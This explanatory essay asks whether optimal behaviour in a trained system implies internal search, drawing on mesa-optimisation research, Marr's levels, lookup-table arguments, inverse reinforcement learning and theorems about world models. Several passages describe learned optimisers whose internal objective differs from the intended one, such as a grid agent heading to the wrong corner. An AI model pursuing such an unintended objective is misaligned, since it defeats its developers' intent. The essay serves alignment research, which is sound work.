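# Does optimal behaviour imply optimisation inside a learned system?

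## What does it mean for a learned system to contain an optimiser?

Engineers train a machine-learning system by choosing a measure of success and a range of situations, called the training distribution, and running an algorithm that adjusts the system's weights (the internal numbers that determine how it responds) to improve its score. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the system observes into actions or outputs. Behaviour is optimal when it gets the highest possible score on a stated measure over a stated range of situations. On some tasks, trained policies reach that score or come very close.

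People tend to say that such a system pursues a goal or searches for the best action, and sometimes this is literally true. A conventional chess program examines many lines of play before each move and picks the one with the best score. But a tic-tac-toe program can play perfectly without searching, by following a short list of rules, so good results alone do not show whether a program searches. The difference matters for AI safety because a system that searches might keep pursuing its goal skilfully in situations that nobody planned for, and that goal might not be the one its developers intended.

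### Optimising in training and optimising in action

Training is itself an optimisation process, and a small example shows how much of the optimisation it can do. An agent starts in any cell of a three-by-three grid and can step up, down, left or right. A flag marks the goal, which stays in the top right corner throughout training, and the agent scores higher for reaching it in fewer steps. Suppose the policy is a table with one move for each of the eight other cells. With four possible moves per cell, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible tables. Four of the cells have two moves that lie on a shortest path and the other four have only one, so 2⁴ = 16 tables are optimal, and training has to find one of them.

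In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) measure optimisation in bits, one for each halving of the space of candidates. Training does all twelve halvings needed to narrow 65,536 tables to 16. When the finished table runs, it retrieves the entry for the current cell without comparing alternatives.

The same paper reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through a space of options (outputs, policies, plans or the like) for those that score high on an objective function, where the system itself explicitly represents that function. Explicit optimisation is a convenient name for this process. When training produces a model that does this, Hubinger and colleagues call the model a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", since its optimising sits one level below the training process. Their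 example of something that isn't an optimiser is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but a human designer did all the searching before the cap existed.

Beren Millidge makes a similar distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimisation computes an answer for each new situation, as a planner does when it searches a tree of possible moves. Amortised optimisation does the heavy computation during training and stores the result as a mapping from situations to answers, so that each later answer takes little computation. Many strong systems combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, runs a tree search but also uses learned estimates of how good a position is, so it doesn't have to play every line out to the end.

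Why would training ever produce a policy that searches, if it can do the searching itself? Suppose the flag could stand in any of the nine cells. A table would then need nine times eight, or 72, entries, whereas a search procedure would need no extra entries at all. Hubinger and colleagues put the point generally in a toy model. Let training have *P* bits of optimisation to spend on an environment with *N* different instances, each of which calls for its own policy. Let *f(x)* be the cost of building a policy that can do *x* bits of optimising by itself when it acts. The optimisation that goes into each instance is then

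$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks, because training has to spread its effort more thinly, while the second term stays the same. *Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges that this model makes questionable simplifications, and it also describes a pressure in the opposite direction. Developers spend far more computation on training most models than on running them, which favours a policy made of ready-made heuristics.

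### Four programs that behave alike

Training on the original grid, with the flag always in the top right, might have ended with any of several policies. Each of these four programs takes a shortest path to that corner from every cell:

- The *table* holds eight entries, one move per cell.
- The *wall rule* is "right until the wall, then up".
- The *distance map* stores every cell's distance from the top right corner (2, 1, 0 along the top row, 3, 2, 1 along the middle and 4, 3, 2 along the bottom) and steps to the neighbour with the lowest number.
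- The *search program* runs a breadth-first search. It lists the cells one step away, then the cells two steps away, and so on, and applies a goal test to each: does this cell hold the flag? Once a cell passes, the program takes the first step of the path that led there. Because it gets to near cells before far ones, that path is a shortest one.

The flag is now moved to the bottom left corner, with no further training. The table below also includes a variant of the search program whose goal test checks whether a cell is the top right corner. The two goal tests give the same results as long as the flag is in the top right corner.

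| Program | Where the agent goes | What a programmer must change to redirect it |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Old corner | Every entry |
| Wall rule | Old corner | Two words ("left" and "down") |
| Distance map | Old corner | Six of the nine numbers |
| Search, testing for the flag | Flag | Nothing |
| Search, testing for the top right corner | Old corner | The goal test |

A failing program misses the flag from all eight other cells, because every step along a shortest path to the top right leads away from the bottom left.

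The corner-testing variant meets the definition of an optimiser as fully as the flag-testing one, because it also generates options, tests them and selects one. It then moves the agent efficiently to an empty corner. A researcher who found breadth-first search inside it would know that it searches, but not what it searches for.

The distance map is harder to classify. It compares up to four neighbours and picks the lowest number, which looks like a very small search. But the numbers were calculated before the program ran, and Millidge counts Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in much the same way, as amortised. Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general, precise definition of "optimizer". The distance map is probably best described as stored optimisation with a one-step comparison on top, and its behaviour on the original grid would not help to settle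 how to classify it.

### Three kinds of objective

The search program and its variant differ in their internal objective, the criterion that a system's own optimisation process uses to score options. The training objective is the criterion used to select between policies during training, which in this example is a short walk to the flag. Hubinger and colleagues call the first the mesa-objective and the second the base objective. Programmers write down the training objective, but not the internal objective of a trained network, which is whatever worked during training. Once training is over, the system's output no longer depends on the training objective.

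A behavioural objective is one that fits the system's behaviour, whatever produces that behaviour. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working back from what the system does to the reward it appears to maximise. On the original grid, "reach the flag" and "reach the top right corner" both fit all the programs, including the wall rule, which has no internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to make the same point. Training rewards an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors or to the red objects, because its behaviour in training fits both objectives.

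Behavioural objectives are also very easy to construct. For example, a brick maximises the objective "score 1 for doing exactly what this brick does, and 0 otherwise". *Defining optimization* lists this among the difficult cases for any definition, since one can always declare that a system's actual trajectory was its target. The paper does not treat the trick as a serious threat, but says that a good definition should deal with it.

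### Levels of description

Cognitive scientists have a standard vocabulary, from the vision researcher David Marr, for systems that do the same thing in different ways. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sets out Marr's three levels and applies them to AI. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that produce or approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical realisation. In Marr's own example, a cash register, the three levels are the theory of addition, the procedure of adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and the wires and transistors (course notes, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*). Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), counted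 four levels and called them "nearly independent".

The four programs in the grid show this near-independence. They are the same at the computational level, since they all solve the same problem perfectly, but they differ at the algorithmic level. Whether a system contains an optimiser is a question about the algorithmic level.

Ku and colleagues argue that the computational level is still a good place to start with AI systems, because people wrote the training objective and so know it. They describe a prediction that follows from the objective alone: a language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of text, should do better when the right answer is a common string. When researchers asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. This result strongly supports the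 method, but it doesn't show what procedure GPT-4 follows when it counts.

Some earlier writers applied Marr's scheme to the learning process, taking the "algorithm" to be the training algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this history and argues that researchers can now study the representations and algorithms of the trained model itself, which is called interpretability.

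### Probes and interventions

If a neural network has learned the grid task and nobody knows which of the programs it resembles, researchers can train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. Even if a probe reads the distance to the top right corner perfectly, this is only weak evidence that the network contains a distance map. With columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom, the distance is six minus the column minus the row, so a very simple probe can extract it from any network that keeps track of its column and row. A network that follows the wall rule could therefore pass the test. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the distance, because the probe only observes the network's activity.

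An intervention changes the internal activity and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the distance map, the neighbours of the centre cell have the values 1 (right), 1 (up), 3 (left) and 3 (down). If we overwrite the 3 on the left with a 0, the agent steps left. If the same edit to a network's activity has the same effect, the network uses that information to choose its move. The prediction has to be specific. Pushing a wall-rule network's activity towards "closer to the corner" might also alter its record of the column and so turn a step right into a step up, even though the network doesn't use distance to choose its move. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) includes both decoding, which is what probes do, and causal manipulation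 among the tools it borrows from neuroscience. Ku and colleagues mention activation patching, in which researchers copy activity from one run of a network into another.

### Other meanings of "optimiser"

Some people define an optimiser by how well we can predict it as one, rather than by its mechanism. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser to the extent that treating it as one helps an observer predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a well-known version. This definition can be applied without looking inside the system, which is an advantage when the inside is unreadable. On the original grid, all four programs count as optimisers, because "the agent will take a shortest path to the flag" predicts each of them without error.

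Daniel Filan made a related point when he interviewed Hubinger on the podcast AXRP. He argued that behaviour should be easier to forecast than internal structure, because gradient descent, the usual training method, selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed about the selection, but replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish between models that will act differently later. He said that which of these models training produces depends on its built-in bias towards some internal structures over others, and that nobody can reason about that bias without saying what an optimiser looks like inside. This reply is convincing if the goal is to forecast what training will produce, but less so if the goal is only to predict how a finished system will behave in familiar situations.

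Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system by its effects on the world. It is a whole physical system, including both the thing that optimises and the thing being optimised, that tends to evolve from a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections still arrives at the same answer if someone overwrites its current estimate in mid-run. A tree also qualifies, because it keeps growing towards full size after someone cuts off a branch. A bottle cap does not, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Hubinger and colleagues agree that a bottle cap is not an optimiser, but they also exclude trees, because they class plants as carriers of heuristics that evolution selected.

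By Flint's definition, the grid forms an optimising system with any of the four programs, because the agent still ends up in the top right if it is moved to another cell in mid-walk. The programs differ in what Flint calls retargetability, which is whether a tiny change to the system can give it a new target and leave it equally robust. The search program is highly retargetable and the table hardly at all. The wall rule falls in between, because changing one or two words can redirect it to any other corner but can't make it stop in the centre.

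Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, thinks that people use the word "optimisation" for two different things. A selection process, such as training, can produce and evaluate many options, and only its final choice counts. A controller gets a single path through the world, and every step along it matters. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which may use a simple internal model of where its target is and steer by formula, without ever comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser covers selection but not control. Demski doubts this is the right choice, because a powerful controller with no search inside it could still push the world into a harmful state.

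Seen from outside, all four grid programs are controllers. The search program, like a chess program, is a controller with a selection process inside, which Demski considers the best way anyone knows to build a very powerful controller. He doesn't formally define the distinction between selection and control, and he is unsure whether it separates kinds of object or only ways of analysing them. For example, a chess program can be analysed as a controller when predicting how it will do against a human opponent, and as a selection process when studying how it searches the game tree.

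## Does optimal behaviour logically require optimisation inside?

Optimal behaviour does not logically require optimisation inside the system. The eight-entry table for the three-by-three grid proves this on a small scale, and the same construction works for far more capable systems. Any policy can be turned into a look-up table if it always responds in the same way to the same history of observations and makes a limited number of moves, with a limited number of possible observations at each one. The table lists every history that could arise and the action the policy takes in response. It behaves exactly as the policy does, so if the policy is optimal, the table is too, even though it never compares options.

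Even if a system does contain an optimiser, its behaviour may fit many objectives. Anyone who infers a particular goal from optimal behaviour must therefore show both that the system contains an optimiser and that the optimiser pursues that goal.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacks the view that intelligence is just a capacity to behave in certain ways. He imagines a machine that uses a giant table to hold a typed conversation lasting at most an hour. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a very large team could in principle fill the table with every string in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C,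 the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on. Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything the interrogator typed.

This machine goes through a list, so in a loose sense it searches. But it only looks for entries that match the conversation so far, and never checks whether one reply is better than another. The programmers made that comparison when they chose the entries. Block also describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays grandmaster-level chess without thinking ahead, because the grandmasters work out all the moves he copies.

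An obvious objection is that nobody could build the conversation machine. Block estimates that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and he supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to a claim about concepts, but it doesn't address the more modest claim that any system small enough to build must do something cleverer than look up its replies.

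Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block considers a definition based on this view, in which intelligence means responding sensibly without such an explosion. He objects that this definition already puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He is right, and the same applies to optimisation, because anyone who rules out a lookup table for its size is no longer arguing from behaviour alone.

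In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami rejects Block's diagnosis and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This dispute is hard to settle while people disagree about what intelligence means. It matters less for the term "optimiser", which Hubinger and colleagues define by a system's internal process.

### Optimisation somewhere in the history

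Somebody had to write Block's list, and training had to find the grid table among 65,536 candidates. Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, based a weaker conjecture on this fact in 2019. He suggested that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be some agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table. Some of those tables would behave like superb agents, but picking them out from the rest might take an agent.

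Garrabrant used "agent-like architecture" to mean, roughly, a world model, a goal and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He wanted the term to be broad enough to include evolution, which could then account for the fixed routines of a digger wasp. He mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that made the conjecture true, useful and faithful to the original question. Making it merely true is easy, because one can define agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce.

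Rice's theorem is another obstacle. It implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If a mechanical check could recognise agent-like architecture in code, and exactly the programs with this architecture behaved like agents, the check would decide which programs behave like agents, and the theorem rules that out. Garrabrant thought that a probabilistic conjecture that included a program's whole history might still have a chance of being true.

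Even if the weaker conjecture is true, we could infer little from it about what is inside a trained network. Gradient descent produces every such network, and it presumably counts as agent-like architecture if evolution does. The conjecture would then hold whether the network had learned a table or a search program.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth returned to asking about the system itself. He invited proofs or disproofs of the stronger statement that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. He did not mean brute-force search, but he expected the search process to be a fairly separate module. In the comments, Alex Flint described how to convert an agent with separate modelling and planning into one that mixes the two but arrives at the same plan in the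 long run. The second agent keeps improving its plan without storing a best model of the world. It generally needs more computation, so a limit on computation might still favour separate modules. Because the second agent still optimises its plan, Flint's example counts against the need for a separate world model, but not against the need for optimisation inside.

Altair, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), tries to turn the question into mathematics. The proposal is to run every policy in some class in every environment in another class and discard the policies that perform badly. A second filter discards policies with long descriptions. This removes the tables, because a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. With ten possible observations per step, a table for twenty steps already needs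 about 10²⁰ rows. The remaining question is how much agent structure the surviving policies must have, on a scale where an ideal agent scores 1 and a table perhaps 0. The theorem that Altair hopes for would supply a minimum, which one can write as

$$\text{structure}(\pi) \;\ge\; g(T, \varepsilon, L)$$

for every policy π that has a description no longer than *L* and that falls short of ideal performance by at most ε over *T* steps. Ideally *g* would approach 1 as *T* grows and as ε and *L* shrink, although *L* must stay large enough for at least one real agent to fit.

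Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because most of the objects in it, including the measure of structure, are undefined. Agent structure might be formally undecidable, or some policies might perform perfectly in the limit without having it. Altair's research group, Dovetail, points out in *Agent structure problem* that either answer would be useful. If the idea is mostly true, developers could infer a system's minimum degree of agency from its performance. If it is false, some reliably capable systems are not agents, and the group expects those to be less dangerous.

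### Every policy is optimal for something

The gap between behaviour and objective is easier to state exactly. In reinforcement learning, a reward function *R(s, a)* gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s*. A policy's score is the sum of its rewards over time, with each step's reward discounted by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. Take any policy π, and define a reward that pays for doing what π does:

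$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so no score can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The policy π earns 1 at every step, so it reaches this maximum and is optimal. This argument assumes nothing about π. For example, a robot that drives into a wall all day is optimal for a reward that gives it 1 for every step it does so. This construction makes the brick's objective from the previous section precise.

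A constant reward is even less informative. If every action in every state earns *c*, every policy scores *c*/(1 − γ), so all policies are optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this kind of problem degeneracy. They work out all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, and *a*₁ is the label for whatever action the policy takes in each state, the condition is

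$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

Here *R* lists the reward for each state, *I* is the identity matrix and *P*ₐ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action *a*. The product of the last two factors is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The condition requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A constant reward makes all states equally valuable, so the left side is zero and every policy satisfies the condition.

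Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from the many solutions, a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This is sensible if the system is already known to be maximising some reward, but it can't be used to show that it is.

If the reward is restricted, saying that a policy is the only best one for some reward is a real claim about behaviour, but it is still not a claim about mechanism. Suppose an agent walks clockwise round the edge of the three-by-three grid forever, and rewards may depend only on which cell it is in. No such reward makes this the only best policy. From the middle of each side, the agent could step to the corner ahead or the corner behind. For stepping ahead to be strictly better, each corner must be worth more than the one before it, all the way round the grid, which is impossible.

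Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour is harder when the observer doesn't know how well the system plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) splits a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. An agent that walks straight to the flag may value the flag and plan well, or it may hate the flag and plan as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict the same steps in every state.

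Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program, doesn't help to choose among the pairs of planner and reward that reproduce a policy. Any such pair can generate the policy with only a little extra code, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The trivial pair, *R*π and a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, also takes only a little extra code to build from the policy, so it is about as simple as any pair can be. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. It concerns an observer who knows the policy perfectly but knows nothing about what produces it, and researchers who can look inside a network are in a better position.

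### The argument from compression

Simplicity is more useful as a constraint on the system itself, where it gives the best argument for expecting optimisation inside. In a ten-by-ten grid, an agent starts in the bottom left corner, the flag is in the top right, and each cell may be open or walled. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A table with one entry for each would take about 40 billion years to write at a trillion entries per second. Many layouts have no route to the flag, but at least 2⁸¹ (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) do, because opening the 19 cells along the left edge and the top leaves a route however the other 81 are set. The breadth-first search from the small grid handles all of these. It examines each cell at most once and looks at up to four neighbours, so it makes at most 400 checks, and its code fits on a page.

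So a system that finds a shortest path in every solvable layout, and that fits in a real computer, is not a table. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give a general version of this argument. They say that tables are practical only in fairly simple environments, and that when a table-based system meets unfamiliar inputs or a new kind of goal, it can do no more than interpolate naively. From this they conclude that an agent in a rich environment has to model the world as it goes along. The case against tables is strong, but the conclusion follows only if tables and world models are the only candidates. (The theorems about world models rely on more specific assumptions.)

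Altair gives a counterexample to the idea that a short, successful program must be an agent. In a maze without loops, "stay against the left wall" always leads to the exit. The rule also works in the ten-by-ten grid, even in layouts with loops, because the start and the flag both touch the outer wall, so an agent that follows that wall will reach the flag whenever there is a route. The agent only needs to remember which way it is facing, and it handles at least 2.4 × 10²⁴ layouts without searching. This behaviour is optimal if success means reaching the flag, but not if it means reaching it in the fewest steps, because the agent walks into dead ends along the wall. How far compression favours search therefore depends on what the system is optimal at.

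Even where a short search program exists, training has to find it. Hubinger and colleagues discuss when this is likely, and several of their conditions go beyond the variety of situations:

- **Pressure towards short descriptions.** Limits on model size and penalties on weights both push this way, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions anyway. With enough of this pressure, training on a single long maze might produce a general maze-solver, because a general path-finding procedure can be shorter than a list of every turn. Compression is unlikely to help if there is no structure to exploit, as when a classifier has to learn random labels.
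- **Room to run a search.** The model must be able to represent the algorithm and have enough steps to carry it out. Memory helps, because the model can store intermediate results, while a penalty on computing time favours ready-made heuristics.
- **A path that training can follow.** Gradient descent makes small changes that improve the score. Half a search algorithm may be no better than none, in which case training may never assemble the whole.

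Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting people may favour search, since a model that can reason about how people optimise could reuse the same machinery for its own optimisation. These are all hypotheses, supported by theoretical arguments rather than experiments.

The most important reply to the compression argument is that there are many possible systems between a lookup table and a search. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) introduced to AI safety the contrast between direct and amortised optimisation, taken from Bayesian statistics. He argues that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem in front of it, while an amortised optimiser finds the best estimate of the solution that its training data support. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, but an amortised one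 would have to see millions of games. It compresses those games into a function, rather than storing them as a table, and the function also gives answers for new positions. How good those answers are depends on how well the network generalises.

A network trained on solved ten-by-ten layouts could work this way by learning to recognise gaps, corridors and dead ends. Suppose it picks a wrong first move in one in a million solvable layouts. A test on 10,000 random solvable layouts would find no mistakes about 99% of the time, although the network would fail on at least 2 × 10¹⁸ layouts. Evaluators would call its behaviour optimal. The compression argument is strongest for a system that is right in every case, which no feasible amount of testing could establish here. Good heuristics could still explain why a system has been right in every case tested.

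A system can also mix direct and amortised optimisation, and *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a later post that summarises Millidge's distinction, treats them as two ends of a spectrum. Millidge thought that powerful search would be hard to fit inside a standard network, because information passes through a fixed number of layers with no loops. He thought it more feasible across many passes, when a language model writes text and then reads it back. But a fixed number of layers does not rule out a short search. A network could mark the flag's cell with a 0, mark the open cells next to it with a 1 in the next layer, and so on outwards, until the agent can follow the falling numbers to the flag. With thirty layers for this, it could calculate every route of up to thirty steps and use learned heuristics for longer ones. On a test with few long routes, it would score almost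 the same as a network that searched for every route.

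## What do theorems prove about the inside of a capable agent?

Even a very large test can leave open what is inside a system. Theorems rest on stronger assumptions about behaviour, such as perfectly consistent choices or competence at a whole class of goals, and prove what must be true of every system that meets them. The classic theorems show only that an agent behaves as if it had a goal. Some recent ones show that the agent must contain a model of the environment, but such a model is neither an objective nor a search.

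### Consistent choices and as-if utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved a theorem about agents that choose between lotteries. A lottery gives certain outcomes with known probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume four things about the agent's preferences:

- Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent (completeness).
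- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity).
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one it prefers (independence).

It follows that there is a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome *x* a number, such that the agent prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when

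$$\sum_x L(x)\,u(x) > \sum_x M(x)\,u(x).$$

An agent's choices determine these numbers, apart from the zero point and the unit. Suppose the agent likes apples best, then pears, then getting nothing. We can set the utility of an apple to 1 and the utility of nothing to 0. If the agent is indifferent between a pear and a 60% chance of an apple, a pear has a utility of 0.6. The agent must then prefer a pear to a 50% chance of an apple.

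This constrains behaviour, unlike the reward for doing whatever the system does, because no utility function fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But the theorem doesn't show what mechanism produces the agent's choices. A programmer could use the fruit utilities to fill in a look-up table, and its choices would fit them perfectly even though the table contains no utilities.

Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to agents that don't know the probabilities. His agent chooses between acts whose outcomes depend on the unknown state of the world. Savage needs more conditions, including the "sure-thing principle". Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. An agent that meets all the conditions behaves as if it assigned a probability to each state and maximised expected utility.

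Savage's theorem attributes beliefs to the agent as well as a goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that this tells us nothing about what the agent has learned about its real environment. We may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random, which requires no learning. They add that most current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's conditions.

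### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made the bolder claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator, such as a heating controller, observes a system's state and responds to keep some outcome as steady as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Its response is therefore a function of the state, and they called that function a model.

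The standard objection is that this is a very weak sense of "model". As Richens and colleagues point out, the function could give the same response to every state. If leaving the heating on is always best, a heater with no controls at all would count as a model of the weather. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) add in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in practice.

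Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021, in which the regulator has to store information before it knows what the information is for. Suppose someone looks at the sky and writes a note for a colleague, who will see the note but not the sky and then decide whether to bet on rain. If a bet always costs 50 cents and pays a dollar, the note only has to say whether rain is more likely than not. If the price could be anything, a 60% chance of rain and a 70% chance need different notes, because a bet that costs 65 cents is worth taking at 70% but not at 60%. Wentworth showed that when the later tasks are varied enough, the stored information must determine the probability of every state of the system, given what the regulator observed. The variety of tasks makes the model necessary, since good control on a single task may need hardly any information.

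### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents that act over many steps. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. An action may have several possible results, but their probabilities never change.

The simplest goals specify target states, or actions to take in them, and whether this must happen now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

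The agent is a policy that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, not that it is rational or has a particular architecture. Competent means that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent would achieve 80% of the time.

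Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem is that the policy alone determines an estimate *P̂* of this probability, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* plus 1/*n*. Richens and colleagues call a full set of these probabilities a world model because it is enough to simulate the environment.

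### Recovering one probability

Suppose that a robot on a slippery floor takes the action "right" in cell A and reaches cell B with probability 0.7. We don't know this number, but we can ask the robot to pursue goals and watch its first move. We offer it a choice:

- move right first and then, in ten tries at "right" from cell A, reach B at most *k* times; or
- move up first and then, in ten such tries, reach B more than *k* times.

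The robot can always return to A and try again, and there is no deadline, so the best chance of success depends only on the 0.7. The first move shows which alternative the robot has chosen. We repeat the question with different values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Up |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Up |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Right |
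| 8 | 85% | 15% | Right |

A perfect agent switches from "up" to "right" at *k* = 7. The procedure subtracts a half from *k* and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. With a hundred tries, the agent switches at *k* = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

An imperfect agent's switching point can give a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.2 the robot must still switch at 7, because the wrong choice at any value of *k* would reduce its chance of success too much. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. Longer goals compensate for this. For a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.145 with ten tries, which need a goal of depth 21, and 0.046 with a hundred tries, which need depth 201. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals make the bound as small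 as we like. The bound allows large relative errors for rare events, so an agent need not have learned about these.

Richens and colleagues also prove that depth is essential, because nobody can recover any transition probability from the choices of an optimal agent that pursues only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce each result, but not how likely that result is. If all actions in a state had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

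Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with depth 200, and then levelled off. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the procedure can work in cases the proof doesn't cover. However, they had built these agents around an explicit model and a planner, and only hid the model from the procedure. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure works, but it doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

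### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

The original proof covers only agents that never act at random and always know what state they are in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that act at random, δ has to be below one half, because a robot could toss a coin to choose its first move and succeed half the time whatever the value of *k*. That is always at least half the best achievable chance, but the coin toss carries no information about the floor.

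The theorem still holds if all the states look the same to the agent. Our robot could wander at random and would eventually complete its ten tries at "right" from cell A without noticing. Only the first move requires any knowledge. Cifuentes explains that the theorem holds here because the goals refer to the real states, which the agent can't see, and because the agent isn't penalised for taking a long time. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. We can therefore learn less from the result about realistic agents with limited senses than it first seems.

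Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With ten tries, the goals in our example cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of success and failure. We can instead offer the robot just two sequences at a time, such as three successes in a row or one failure. A perfect agent would choose three successes (probability 0.343) over one failure (0.3), but one failure over four successes (0.240). From these two choices, we can work out that the probability of success is between about 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error with such goals shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

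### Which parts of the model can be certified?

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, and a single δ for all goals hides this. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that choosing a larger δ doesn't avoid the problem. For any δ below 1, every suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on the goal and its current state does worse than δ permits on some sufficiently deep goal.

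They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For a certified transition, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P),$$

provided that δ is below one half. In their experiments this came to 0.67% at depth 100, compared with 5.31% for the original bound.

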